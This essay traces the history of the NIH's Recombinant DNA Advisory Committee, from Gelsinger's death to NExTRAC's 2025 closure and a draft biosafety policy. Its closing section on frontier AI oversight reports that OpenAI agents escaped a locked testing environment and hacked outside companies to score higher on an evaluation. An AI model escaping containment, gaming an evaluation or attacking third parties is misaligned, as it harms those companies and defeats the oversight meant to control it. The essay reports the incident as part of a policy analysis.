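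The proposal met public resistance, and in November the NIH offered a compromise. It would keep the RAC but cut it from 25 members to 15, and the committee would no longer take part in approving protocols. Its new duties would be to pick out novel experiments for public discussion, identify new ethical, scientific and safety issues, review trial data in public, and suggest topics for the conferences Varmus wanted. The NIH adopted the change in 1997.

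Histories date the RAC's loss of the power to approve to 1995, 1996 or 1997. All three are defensible, since the agencies made their agreement in 1995, the NIH proposed to give up approval in 1996, and it amended the Guidelines in 1997. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* suggests that the RAC in effect became a public advisory committee for the FDA.

The opponents of abolition had saved the RAC's public meetings and, with them, some of its influence. Investigators at institutions with NIH funding still had to submit their protocols and complete the committee's process. *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (Gostin, Altevogt and Pope, 2014) describes the RAC as "technically advisory" but in practice a prerequisite for research. The RAC could make investigators wait and answer questions in front of reporters, but even if their answers were bad, it could not stop them from treating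 patients once the other bodies had agreed.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. In September 1999, researchers running a trial at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He died four days later, at 18.

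The FDA, the university and the federal office that protects research participants all investigated. According to the Institute of Medicine, they found several shortcomings in the trial and significant gaps in its oversight. These included problems with the reporting of serious adverse events, the researchers' conflicts of interest, and the FDA's failure to share enough information with the NIH and the RAC.

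The reporting problem extended well beyond Penn. The RAC had reviewed adverse event reports from gene transfer trials since the early 1990s, when one of its members suggested the practice. The Guidelines required investigators to send these reports to the NIH, but many sent them only to the FDA. Writers often repeat that the NIH had received reports of only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, or about 6 percent. The Institute of Medicine gives no number, saying only that "many investigators" failed to report to the NIH, so the exact share is less certain than the fact that many reports were missing.

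The failure had serious consequences because the RAC could warn other researchers at an open meeting about a danger that the FDA had to keep largely confidential, but only if the RAC knew about it.

### Would the power of approval have saved him?

The NIH's decision to give up approval probably did not lead to Gelsinger's death two years later. The RAC had approved the Penn protocol for his trial in 1995, while the NIH director still had the power to refuse it. The Institute of Medicine points out that the committee did not know about the aspects of the study that broke the rules, so the violations happened despite its review. A committee that approves a trial in advance judges a written plan and cannot see what the researchers will do two or three years later, or what they will leave out of their reports.

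The FDA's record supports the same conclusion. The agency had the legal power to block the trial or suspend it once it had started, and it was receiving more of the adverse event reports than the NIH. It still did not prevent the death, so a second agency with the same power and less information probably would not have either.

The opposing argument is that investigators cooperate more with a body that can refuse them. The team behind the gene-marking study produced its data when the director withheld approval. After 1997, investigators who failed to report to the NIH no longer had to fear that the agency would reject their next protocol, although it could still withhold funding. Some researchers may have concluded that only the FDA mattered. Testing this argument would require comparing reporting before and after the change, and the 1995 approval of Penn's trial shows that the older system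 also missed things.

A stronger power than the one the RAC lost might have made a difference. If the NIH had been able to suspend every trial using a particular type of virus, and the RAC had received every report of harm as it occurred, the members could plausibly have noticed a pattern across trials and stopped the Penn study before Gelsinger enrolled. But the reports would have mattered more than the power, because the committee would not have known when to use it without them. Once the committee had the reports, a public warning might have been enough, since the FDA and the local committees could then have stopped the trial themselves.

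On balance, the approval that the NIH gave up in 1997 would probably not have saved Gelsinger. Prompt and complete reporting might have.

Most of the reforms that followed dealt with information. The NIH and the FDA agreed to coordinate their reporting and later built the public trial database, GeMCRIS. In 2000 the FDA announced a new plan for monitoring gene therapy trials, and the NIH moved the RAC's review ahead of review by the IRBs and IBCs. These local committees, which could refuse a trial, would then have the RAC's comments before they voted. Congress held hearings but passed no law, and the NIH did not regain its power to approve trials.

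The FDA used such a power in 2003, when it imposed a temporary moratorium on trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells. It eased the moratorium later that year. The RAC could have recommended a pause, but researchers would have been free to ignore it.

### From every protocol to one in five

The share of protocols that the RAC discussed in public fell from 100 percent in 1992 to 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012, according to figures that the NIH gave the Institute of Medicine.

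These percentages do not measure how many reviews the committee carried out, because the number of protocols also changed. Nor is the decline evidence that the NIH was pushing the RAC aside, since the members' own recommendations largely determined which protocols they discussed in this period. It partly reflects their judgment that most trials raised nothing new. Even so, the four in five investigators whose protocols were not chosen for public review still had to answer the questions in Appendix M, formerly the "Points to Consider", and wait for the RAC's decision.

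### The Institute of Medicine's advice

In 2013 the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC should keep reviewing individual trials. The institute assembled a committee of scientists, physicians, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates. The committee worked on the principle that a regulatory burden should be lifted if doing so would not endanger participants.

In the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), the committee praised the RAC for almost 40 years of service and credited it with earning public trust. It also concluded that gene transfer, as a field, was no longer novel enough to justify a layer of review that other risky research did not receive. In the committee's view, the RAC's review of individual protocols now offered a unique benefit only in special circumstances.

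Gostin and colleagues, summarizing the recommendations in a medical journal, wrote that these reviews rarely added value and caused significant delays and administrative burdens. The evidence for this is thin. They cite only a one-page commentary, and neither they nor the institute counted how many trials the RAC had made safer or delayed. The argument from fairness is better, because by 2013 a researcher testing a familiar vector had to go before a federal committee, while one testing an unfamiliar nanoparticle did not.

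The institute recommended that the RAC review a protocol only if the other bodies could not do so adequately and at least one of these conditions applied:

1. The trial would use a new vector, new genetic material or a new method of delivery in people for the first time.
2. The safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model whose value nobody had confirmed.
3. The vector, gene or method of delivery might be toxic in ways that were not widely known, so that other reviewers would struggle to assess it.

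The authors tried the criteria on three trials that the RAC had recently chosen for public review.

| Trial | Why the RAC chose it | Outcome under the new criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A virus that can replicate, given by vein to patients with brain tumors | In a related study, a patient fell ill with large amounts of virus in the blood | Possible review, under the third condition |
| A gene delivered to the brain and spinal cord of children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease | The gene and the route were new, and so was the disease | Review, under the first condition |
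| A gene meant to cut off the blood supply of head and neck tumors | It was the product's first US trial, and members had questions about the design | No review |

The head and neck trial shows that the RAC would give up public review. RAC members wanted to know why the trial included chemotherapy drugs that the previous phase had not tested, and why no group of patients would receive chemotherapy with radiation. An FDA reviewer could ask these good questions just as well, but the public would not hear the answers.

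The institute also listed features that would not count as novel: a new disease, a vulnerable group of participants, or the first use of gene transfer for enhancement. In 1982, by contrast, the President's Commission had wanted the RAC to consider what people meant to do with the technique as well as the risk of accidents, and enhancement was one of its main worries. Under the new criteria, even the first trial to improve healthy people would not count as novel if the vector and the gene were familiar. The NIH director could still select a protocol for review if it raised significant social or ethical concerns, but discussion of such questions then depended on one official, whose agency funded much of the research.

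The institute also wanted to stop the RAC from choosing which protocols it reviewed, arguing that a committee that selects its own cases can perpetuate itself. It suggested that the NIH consider public review for other new medical technologies, with the RAC as one possible model.

### The 2016 rule and its three reviews

The NIH adopted the institute's three technical conditions almost word for word, and the new rule took effect on April 27, 2016. The institute had expected the director's office to identify suitable protocols in consultation with others, but under the final rule, according to the Federal Register, requests for review could come "solely" from the IRBs and IBCs at the trial's initial sites. One of them had to state that the protocol would benefit significantly from RAC review, and the NIH then had 10 working days to decide whether the protocol met the criteria. Investigators,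 companies, and hospitals that joined the trial later could not request a review. The director could still select a protocol independently.

The NIH received 11 letters about the proposal, from universities, companies and trade organizations. Most supported it, though some writers disliked losing the RAC's expertise, which local committees had relied on. The NIH replied that committees could recruit temporary experts when they needed help. There was little sign of the public resistance that had saved the RAC in 1996.

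The RAC kept the power to delay a trial, but only at the request of a local committee or the director. If the NIH agreed to a review, the IBC could not approve the trial until the RAC had finished.

Few such requests succeeded. By August 2018 the RAC had reviewed 3 of the 275 protocols submitted since the change (Mezher, 2018, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*), or about 1 percent. At the 2012 rate of 20 percent, it would have reviewed 55.

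One explanation for the small number of reviews is that the field had matured and the criteria were working. The institute had asked for the criteria to be interpreted strictly, and the FDA had approved three gene therapies in 2017. In *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), NIH cited the small number of reviews as a reason to end them altogether.

The criteria alone may not account for such a large drop. Of the institute's three sample trials, one clearly qualified and another might have. These were illustrations, not a random sample, but if even a third of the protocols that the RAC used to review had met the new conditions, it would have seen about 18 in this period instead of 3. The new way of starting a review could explain much of the gap. A local committee that asked for a review would delay a trial at its own institution and admit that it lacked the expertise to judge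 the trial. It also saw mainly its own institution's protocols, so it could not easily tell whether a toxicity was appearing elsewhere.

*Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* objected to the use of this figure as a reason to end the reviews. The NIH had made reviews hard to obtain, so the low number of reviews is weak evidence that few trials needed one.

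## The end of case review in 2019 and of the committee in 2025

In August 2018 the NIH proposed to stop sending individual trials to the RAC, arguing that other bodies were already doing the committee's work. It made the change in April 2019. In 2025 it closed the RAC's successor, NExTRAC. The official reason this time was to save money.

### The argument for ending case review

In proposing to end case review, the NIH pointed to the field's progress. Researchers had turned some gene transfer experiments into treatments, and the FDA had licensed several products. This progress was real for gene therapy as a whole, but since 2016 the RAC had reviewed only exceptional trials, and a field with licensed products can still produce a trial unlike any before it. In a comment published by NIH (2018), James Trout pointed out that CRISPR and engineered T cells had only recently reached patients. Researchers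 were still learning what could go wrong, including damage to DNA far from the intended cut.

The NIH also argued that other oversight had developed. Investigators had originally reported to two agencies because the FDA regulated the trials while the NIH provided a forum for open discussion. By 2018, the NIH wrote, newer systems provided "some of these functions". It cited the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, revised federal rules protecting research participants, and draft FDA guidance on how to manufacture gene therapies and how long to follow patients. None of these required investigators to answer questions in public before treating anyone.

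David Emery, a consultant who had chaired the biosafety committees of more than 300 institutions, supported the proposal but warned that the ClinicalTrials.gov registry lacked information local committees needed to assess risk. It had no required field to identify a trial as gene transfer or to name its gene and vector.

The NIH had a stronger argument when it appealed to equal treatment. Gene transfer investigators had to send protocols, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious harm to both agencies, and other clinical researchers did not. But the NIH could have ended this inequality either by dropping the extra review or by extending it to other unusual trials, and the Institute of Medicine had suggested some of each in 2014. The NIH dropped the review and gave the renamed committee a wider range of subjects but no trials to examine.

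Some people doubted that IBCs could manage without the RAC's expertise. NIH replied that "historically" only about 20 percent of protocols had gone to public review, and only 1 percent had met the 2016 criteria, so IBCs were used to working independently. The 20 percent figure matches 2012 but not the early 1990s. It also leaves out the comments that RAC members sent on the other protocols before 2016. Most local committees had therefore been reviewing trials that national experts had already checked.

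### What ended and what stayed

| Subject | Before April 2019 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a gene transfer trial with the NIH | Required | Ended |
| RAC review of individual trials | Possible under the 2016 criteria | Ended |
| Amendments, annual reports and reports of harm to patients | Sent to the NIH as well as the FDA | No longer sent to the NIH, even for trials already registered |
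| IBC approval | Required, and covered consent forms as well as biosafety | Required, but for biosafety only |
| FDA and IRB review | Required | Unchanged |
| Reports of spills and accidental exposures | Sent to the NIH | Unchanged |

Institutions still had to tell the NIH if a laboratory accident exposed a technician to an engineered virus, but not if the same virus made a patient seriously ill in a trial. The NIH had proposed limiting the Guidelines' stated purpose to "biosafety practices and containment principles". This brought them close to the subject that the organizers of the Asilomar conference had chosen in 1975.

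The RAC also lost what remained of its laboratory role. Scientists had needed review by the RAC and approval by the NIH director to give a microbe a drug resistance that it did not acquire naturally and that might make a disease harder to treat. Under the proposal, they needed only the director's approval, after a public notice and 15 days for comments. Trout objected that the director most needed outside advice on experiments this risky.

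The amended Guidelines did not apply when a doctor gave an experimental product to a single patient under the FDA's expanded access rules, which allow treatment outside an ordinary trial. Emery thought this was a mistake, because an engineered virus is just as hazardous to a nurse when only one patient receives it.

### The public comments

The NIH accepted comments until October 16, 2018. Of the first seven commenters, three opposed the change, two supported it with revisions, and two mainly wanted clearer instructions for local committees. Seven early comments are too few to measure opinion.

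Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, was one of the opponents. He wrote that he first became alarmed about his son's trial when he learned that the FDA had dropped a planned network for sharing reports of harm among gene therapy researchers. He believed the FDA already had data that should have stopped the trial at a tenth of the dose Jesse received. He also thought the RAC was about to lose its authority to approve trials, which it had lost in 1997. That error does not affect his argument about sharing reports of harm. The NIH had worked after Jesse's death to make sure it received these reports, but it stopped collecting them in 2019.

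Trout worried that many local committees lacked the expertise to assess risks in a hospital. He cited NIH figures showing that the number of registered IBCs had grown by 59 percent in ten years, and said that most of them reviewed clinical trials. He also said that pharmacy staff often handled gene therapy products as if they were chemotherapy. Evan Anderson, of Emory University, complained that studies of engineered T cells were filling his colleagues' meetings, although these studies carried little risk of infection. He wanted a standard way to approve them without full review. Both men could be right, since a committee at a research university might see dozens of similar trials while one at a small clinic was seeing its first. The NIH replied that committees could recruit outside experts.

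The NIH did change one part of its plan. It had wanted to end an IBC's oversight as soon as the last participant received the final dose. Emery and Philip Barruel, of the University of California, Davis, pointed out that patients can keep shedding an engineered virus after that. The NIH then allowed committees to choose a later end point, much as Emery had suggested.

### What NExTRAC produced

NIH lists four reports by the new committee.

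| Date | Subject | What the NIH had asked |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | A framework for the committee's own work | How to identify technologies that would benefit from public discussion |
| September 2021 | Gene drives | Whether laboratory rules were adequate, and under what conditions the NIH could support field releases |
| September 2023 | Data science | Which research needs increasingly detailed data about individuals, and how people feel about sharing it |
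| November 2025 | Public engagement | How to involve the public in designing clinical research and in spreading its results |

The gene drive report had the clearest effect, since it led to the laboratory rules that NIH published in April 2024. The rules came more than two years after the report, which was slow by the standards of the early 1980s.

The last two reports had little to do with genetic engineering. Under its charter, NExTRAC considered subjects on which the NIH asked for advice, and it met about twice a year. Its members could not select a trial that worried them for review, as the RAC's members could before 2016, and investigators did not have to answer their questions.

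### Animal organs as a test case

Stephanie Solomon Cargill, a bioethicist at Albany Medical College, argued in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies* (2026) that in 2019 the NIH had eliminated three national mechanisms, for guidance, monitoring and review. She used xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, to test the system that remained.

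Xenotransplantation is a good test because an animal organ could carry a virus that infects the patient and then the patient's family, who never agreed to take part in the research. Protecting relatives is not an IRB's main job, and many IBCs have no expert on animal viruses. The federal health department once had an advisory committee on xenotransplantation, which drafted advice on informed consent in 2004.

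At its first meeting, NExTRAC identified xenotransplantation as a possible subject for debate, but it never took it up. Cargill thought xenotransplantation met the committee's own criteria and saw the omission as a failure to look ahead. She also criticized NExTRAC for not giving local committees the specialist help that the RAC had provided. She recommended standing national review under guidelines rather than regulations, which she thought would be too inflexible for technologies whose risks were still uncertain.

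Cargill noted that interested parties wrote two of the articles in favor of retiring or refocusing the RAC. One was the president of the gene therapists' professional society, and the other was James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, but it does not show that they were wrong.

Finch and Gostin replied to Cargill. Lawrence Gostin had chaired the Institute of Medicine committee that recommended narrowing the RAC's role, so he too had a record to defend. But he and Finch conceded that local committees have limited capacity to address ethical questions, that the FDA has no power to consider objections based on values, and that standing national review would relieve local committees of a burden.

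Finch and Gostin were more forgiving of NExTRAC, and blamed its structure and limited resources for what it had left undone. Its members had acknowledged in their framework that more technologies would qualify for discussion than they could ever address, and had said that their criteria were not a checklist. Finch and Gostin wanted a reformed NExTRAC or a similar body, with adequate funding and continuous deliberation, although they doubted the money would be available soon.

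Cargill's test case is better evidence about NExTRAC than about the decision to end case review. Animal organs had never been the RAC's main subject, so it might not have examined these transplants even in its old role. Still, a committee that reviews protocols has to deal with whatever researchers are about to do, while one that discusses a few chosen subjects may never reach a technology that surgeons have already started to use.

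### The closure of NExTRAC

In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, told NExTRAC's members by email that their committee was closing, according to a report by the health news site STAT, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June.

The official records that followed seem to contradict this. On September 4 Bhattacharya signed a notice, NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), which announced the "re-establishment" of NExTRAC. He declared that the committee's activities were in the public interest and that its advice would help the NIH best perform the related duties. The NIH filed a new two-year charter on September 24, and the committee held its last meeting five days later. In August 2026 the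 NIH's web page still described NExTRAC in the present tense, with a "current" working group.

Most likely, the committee's authority ended in June and the NIH revived it so that it could finish its last report. Under federal law, an advisory committee cannot meet without a charter on file. The September 4 notice announced only one meeting, whose main business was the draft report on public engagement. If this explanation is right, the statement about the public interest was a legal formality rather than a change of mind. The charter does not expire until September 2027, so the committee may still formally exist.

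NIH's agenda, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) Virtual Meeting* (2025), set aside 25 minutes to welcome the members and recognize their accomplishments, followed by an hour and a half for their proposals on giving the public a larger role in clinical research. Bhattacharya praised the work for addressing one of his priorities, rebuilding trust. His praise left some members confused about why he was closing the committee.

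The federal database of advisory committees lists cost cutting as the reason for ending NExTRAC, according to Abrams. The savings were small. By the charter's estimates, the committee cost about $421,000 a year, including staff. The NIH spent nearly $18 billion on clinical research in fiscal year 2022, about 43,000 times as much.

NExTRAC was one of 75 advisory committees that the health department terminated in 2025, out of 273 at the start of the year. Of the 75, 49 were at the NIH, and most of those had evaluated grant applications. The scale of the cuts suggests a general effort to reduce the number of committees, not a judgment that NExTRAC had done poor work.

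Bhattacharya told the members that the closure did not mean he was less committed to seeking advice. He said public discussion of new biotechnologies would continue through "alternative avenues", but did not make clear what these would be. A former member told STAT that the administration was "closing our eyes" to the technological future. Public Citizen, which often testifies at advisory committee meetings, called the wider cuts harmful to public health. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the losses from such closures are hard to quantify.

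NExTRAC produced four reports and one change to the Guidelines in six years. That is a modest output, and a critic could fairly ask whether anyone would miss the committee. But it cost little, and Finch and Gostin attribute its low output partly to how few resources it had. Its record was at least as much a reason to redesign it as to close it.

### The draft biosafety policy

The NIH began to replace the Guidelines in the same month as NExTRAC's last meeting. On September 9, 2025, it announced an initiative to modernize biosafety oversight. In his statement on the launch, the NIH director described the IBCs as the "front lines" of the system.

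According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency held six regional listening sessions, met with many organizations and considered more than 200 comments before it published a draft on August 19, 2026. Some of the advice conflicted. Representatives of Biosafety Now, a campaign group, wanted legally binding rules that applied to everyone and made public involvement central (NIH, *Biosafety Now Summary*, 2026). At a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology, one suggestion was to give institutions' biosafety officers more autonomy instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments (NIH, *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary*, 2026).

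The NIH consulted far more people than it had in 1975 but gave them less control over the text. The first RAC had voted on its rules item by item, whereas this time the NIH wrote the draft itself.

The new policy would apply to research on hazards, whatever technique had produced them. Recombinant DNA would lose the special status it has had since 1976. The policy would cover natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins, and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can spread through the brain. NIH defines genetic modification to include lasting changes that researchers make with chemicals or radiation, or by growing a virus through many generations. The policy would not cover the release of organisms outdoors.

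The draft divides approval among three levels. It relies on four risk groups for microbes, ranging from those that do not normally make healthy adults ill (group 1) to those that cause the most serious diseases (group 4).

| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| The NIH and the IBC | New microbes with no recommended containment level; a first request to lower containment for microbes in groups 3 and 4 |
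| The full IBC | Natural microbes in groups 3 and 4; many genetically modified viruses and organisms; prions; trials of products that can replicate, shed or integrate into a patient's DNA |
| One IBC member or a small group of members | Natural microbes in group 2; modified microbes in group 1; well-studied cell lines; minor changes to approved projects |

The lowest level, called delegated review, would save time on routine work. The other committee members would learn of each approval when a colleague granted it, and the details would go into the minutes of the next meeting. They could therefore raise doubts only after the research had permission to start.

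The draft might also bring some exempt work back under review. It covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health", and the NIH could interpret this phrase narrowly enough to leave out routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12. But the draft lists modified microbes in group 1 for delegated review, so under a broad interpretation, experiments that have been exempt for more than 40 years would need at least one person's approval.

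A separate federal policy for the most dangerous work prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and some research abroad. The NIH has paused projects that it identified as ones that may fit this description. The government has therefore kept central control over a small class of experiments while giving local committees more discretion over the rest.

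The largest gain in openness would come from incident reports. The public can currently get them through a freedom of information request, according to the NIH's comparison of the old and new rules. Under the draft, institutions would have to post every incident report online after removing protected information, and keep it there for at least five years. This would include reports of lower-risk incidents that they need not send to the NIH. The NIH would publish an annual summary. A new national center would also collect confidential reports of near misses, which the NIH could not use to punish an institution unless someone had been infected or an organism had escaped. Keeping these reports confidential is reasonable, because complete openness might discourage people from admitting to an error that harmed no one.

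Each IBC would still need two community members with no other connection to the institution. However, if an institution chose one of its own scientists to carry out delegated reviews, the community members would have no say before those projects began. The draft encourages committees to open their meetings but does not require it.

The policy would also keep the NIH's old method of enforcement, which is to attach conditions to the money it gives institutions. The draft encourages everyone else to follow its principles voluntarily, but offers them none of the services that companies received under the 1980 scheme. The NIH did ask for ideas on how to encourage compliance.

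The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled a final policy for that fall, but none seems to have appeared by early December, so the NIH Guidelines still apply. The new policy would take effect six months after publication, so it could not bind anyone before June 2027.

### What local openness can replace

The draft could be better for people who live near a laboratory than anything the RAC offered. The RAC had stopped examining most laboratory work by the early 1980s. Neighbors who could read a university's incident reports would know whether it had recently had an escape or an infection, and could compare its record with those of other institutions.

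Someone thinking of joining a gene therapy trial would gain much less. If Penn proposed its 2016 CRISPR trial today, an IBC would consider the risk of spills and shedding, and its minutes would appear online after the decision. The RAC's members were more concerned about the university's financial interests and the wording of the consent form. The IRB and the FDA would now handle those issues, and both review trials in private. The FDA sometimes holds public advisory meetings, but these are usually about products close to approval and have become less common. Abrams counts 41 days of such meetings in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

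A danger that appears in several places at once is also hard to notice from local records. The NIH's annual summary could help people notice one in laboratory accidents, but no public source has done the same for gene therapy patients since the agency stopped updating its trial database in 2018. The FDA still receives the reports but cannot share everything it finds.

Some IBCs are not very local, either. An institution can have an outside organization run its committee, and many institutions may share one expert, as Emery's experience shows. This sensibly addresses Trout's complaint about inexperienced committees, but it leaves the two community members as the main link to the people nearby. The draft would at least require institutions to disclose the arrangement.

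Questions about whether anyone should use a technology at all are the hardest to settle locally. Two residents of one city cannot decide for the whole country whether surgeons should transplant animal organs that might carry new infections. Committees in different cities could reach different answers, and a researcher might go where the answer was yes, much as Martin Cline did in 1980.

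## What the case suggests for public review of frontier AI research

People who want outside oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often cite recombinant DNA as a precedent. Their argument is an analogy, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In the 1970s genetic engineering was new and possibly dangerous, and nobody could measure the risk.
2. A public committee let the research proceed under rules that could change, and this worked.
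3. Frontier AI research resembles genetic engineering in the ways that matter.
4. Frontier AI research should therefore have a committee of the same kind.

### Who accepts the argument

Few people deny that the risks were uncertain, although James Watson later thought scientists had been wrong to assume danger. Grace found that scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975. The analogy holds either way, because it requires only that the people making the decision could not tell how dangerous the work was.

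Whether the oversight worked is more contentious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the Asilomar conference as evidence that high-risk research can go ahead under careful controls, and credits the precautions with decades of work without a documented public health incident. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* likewise concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible. Both give most of the credit to a four-day meeting, although the RAC wrote the detailed rules and revised them for years. The clean record also describes laboratory research better than human trials, since Jesse Gelsinger died in one of those trials.

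The feared organisms turned out to be close to harmless, so the precautions were never really tested. Grace illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month. Procedures that halved the chance of an escape would prevent half of the illness if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilization. She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down their field on a moderate suspicion of danger, given how much they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation. Hurlbut's objection to the precedent is that self-regulation bred distrust.

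The RAC's history gives limited support to public review of frontier AI research. The committee let a promising field continue and relaxed the rules fastest where it had the most data, and in retrospect the early caution hindered researchers fairly little. But nobody knows whether the same precautions would have stopped a disaster.

In 2015, Grace asked how closely AI resembled recombinant DNA. She judged both risks to be novel and hard to reason about, with few safe ways to learn from mistakes. She also found two large differences. Many eminent biologists had led the work on recombinant DNA risk, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments already planned, while people working on AI safety were mostly preparing for dangers at least 15 years away.

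Both differences have shrunk since Grace examined the analogy, so it is now stronger in these respects. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking for the means to slow AI development.

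The main dispute today is about who does the research. Harvard International Review calls recombinant DNA a useful precedent but notes that academic scientists led that work, whereas private companies employ most AI developers. In a 2008 article quoted in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), Paul Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, warning that it would "simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field.

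Even a close resemblance would not show that AI needs a committee, since a regulator with legal powers might do better. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy in US states, gives some reason to doubt committees. Many of the state panels it examined mainly recommended more deliberation, data collection or committees. Connecticut's panel wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep updating state law without saying which laws. But these were study panels and had no experiments to judge. The RAC had to answer particular researchers who were waiting to start work, which made it harder to end a meeting by calling for further discussion.

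### Where the resemblance holds

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI in 2026 | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | NIH grants, on which most university biologists depended | Companies pay for their own research | Only if a government uses another lever |
| Sorting by risk in advance | Mostly by the source of the DNA, with much guesswork | Partly possible, by training data, scale and tested abilities | In part |
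| Containment | Laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria | Isolated computers and limits on access | Weakly |
| Effect of new evidence | Lowered concern about the standard laboratory strain | Has raised concern, including among developers | No |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, mainly in manufacturing | Trade secrets, and findings that could help an attacker | In part, with more to hide |
| Number of actors | A handful of laboratories in 1975, then many | A few leading companies, then anyone with a copy of a released model | At the frontier |

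The lack of grants is a serious obstacle, but a government can set conditions on other things that researchers need. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes doing this with computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but AI systems that do research on their own need so much computing that a regulator could intervene there. The RAC's history offers some indirect support. Gene therapy companies without NIH grants still submitted their trials for review because they needed hospitals that had such grants. Large data centers could play the same role for AI. Conditions on computing would become less effective if developers learned to build equally capable models with less of it, so any threshold would need regular revision.

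AI research is harder to sort by risk than cloning experiments were. In 1977 a biologist could look up frog DNA or a tumor virus before starting work, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only by training and testing it. Some sorting is still possible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a separate company framework that requires more safeguards as the risks from a model's capabilities rise. Participants in the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar proposed "data access levels" for AI models used in biology, inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. According to Rice University, they warned that these levels would not be enough without other measures, such as checking users' credentials.

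The participants had in mind the recent example of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers had left the sequences of viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the viral data back in and posted the altered model online. A developer's classification of a model as low-risk may therefore not apply to versions that others modify.

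The Evo 2 case also shows why containment is the weakest part of the analogy. Isolated computers correspond to the NIH's laboratory barriers, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs. Nothing obviously corresponds to the weakened bacteria, since a copied model works as well outside the company as inside it. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and cut off users, but this protection ends once someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

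Evidence about the risks of AI has also moved in the opposite direction from evidence about recombinant DNA. The RAC began with strict rules and loosened them as tests with *E. coli* K-12 proved reassuring, whereas AI developers began with few binding rules and have become more worried. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. After the July escape, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that events over the previous few months had convinced him that progress must slow. Executives' statements are weaker evidence than experiments, because executives also have commercial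 reasons for what they say. But the escape is a documented event, and the RAC never faced anything comparable in its early years.

Researchers and companies mostly welcomed the RAC's revisions because these removed burdens. An AI committee might have to add burdens to products that companies were already selling, and could then expect much more resistance. The NIH's closest precedent for adding burdens is its 2024 rules on gene drives, but those affected few laboratories.

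Secrecy would also be a greater problem for AI review than it was for the RAC, which discussed companies' production plans in closed meetings but clinical trials in public. Harvard International Review notes that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The safety reason has no close parallel in the RAC's work on insulin. A published account of how an AI agent broke out of a test could help others make an agent do the same. *Agentic Economies* calls the problem "fundamentally asymmetric", since AI could generate dangerous knowledge quickly and nobody could recall it once it spread.

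A few companies lead frontier AI research, so a committee like the RAC could learn who they are and what they are planning. But the companies do not all answer to one government. The Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In 1976, by contrast, Britain and the United States could adopt different rules for cloning without having to inspect each other's laboratories.

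### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have borrowed from the 1975 conference more often than from the committee that followed it. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar. It produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organizations later signed. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. One, for example, gives people rights over data they generate but not over data others collect about them.

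In March 2023 the institute published a letter that cited the principles and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but development appeared to speed up, and Elon Musk, who had signed, then started his own AI company.

The biologists deferred their experiments first, then met to agree on precautions, and the NIH made those precautions a condition of its grants. In AI, the principles came six years before the call for a pause, and no funder enforced either. It also helped the biologists that most signers of the 1974 letter could postpone the work themselves, while most signers of the 2023 letter had no control over a frontier laboratory.

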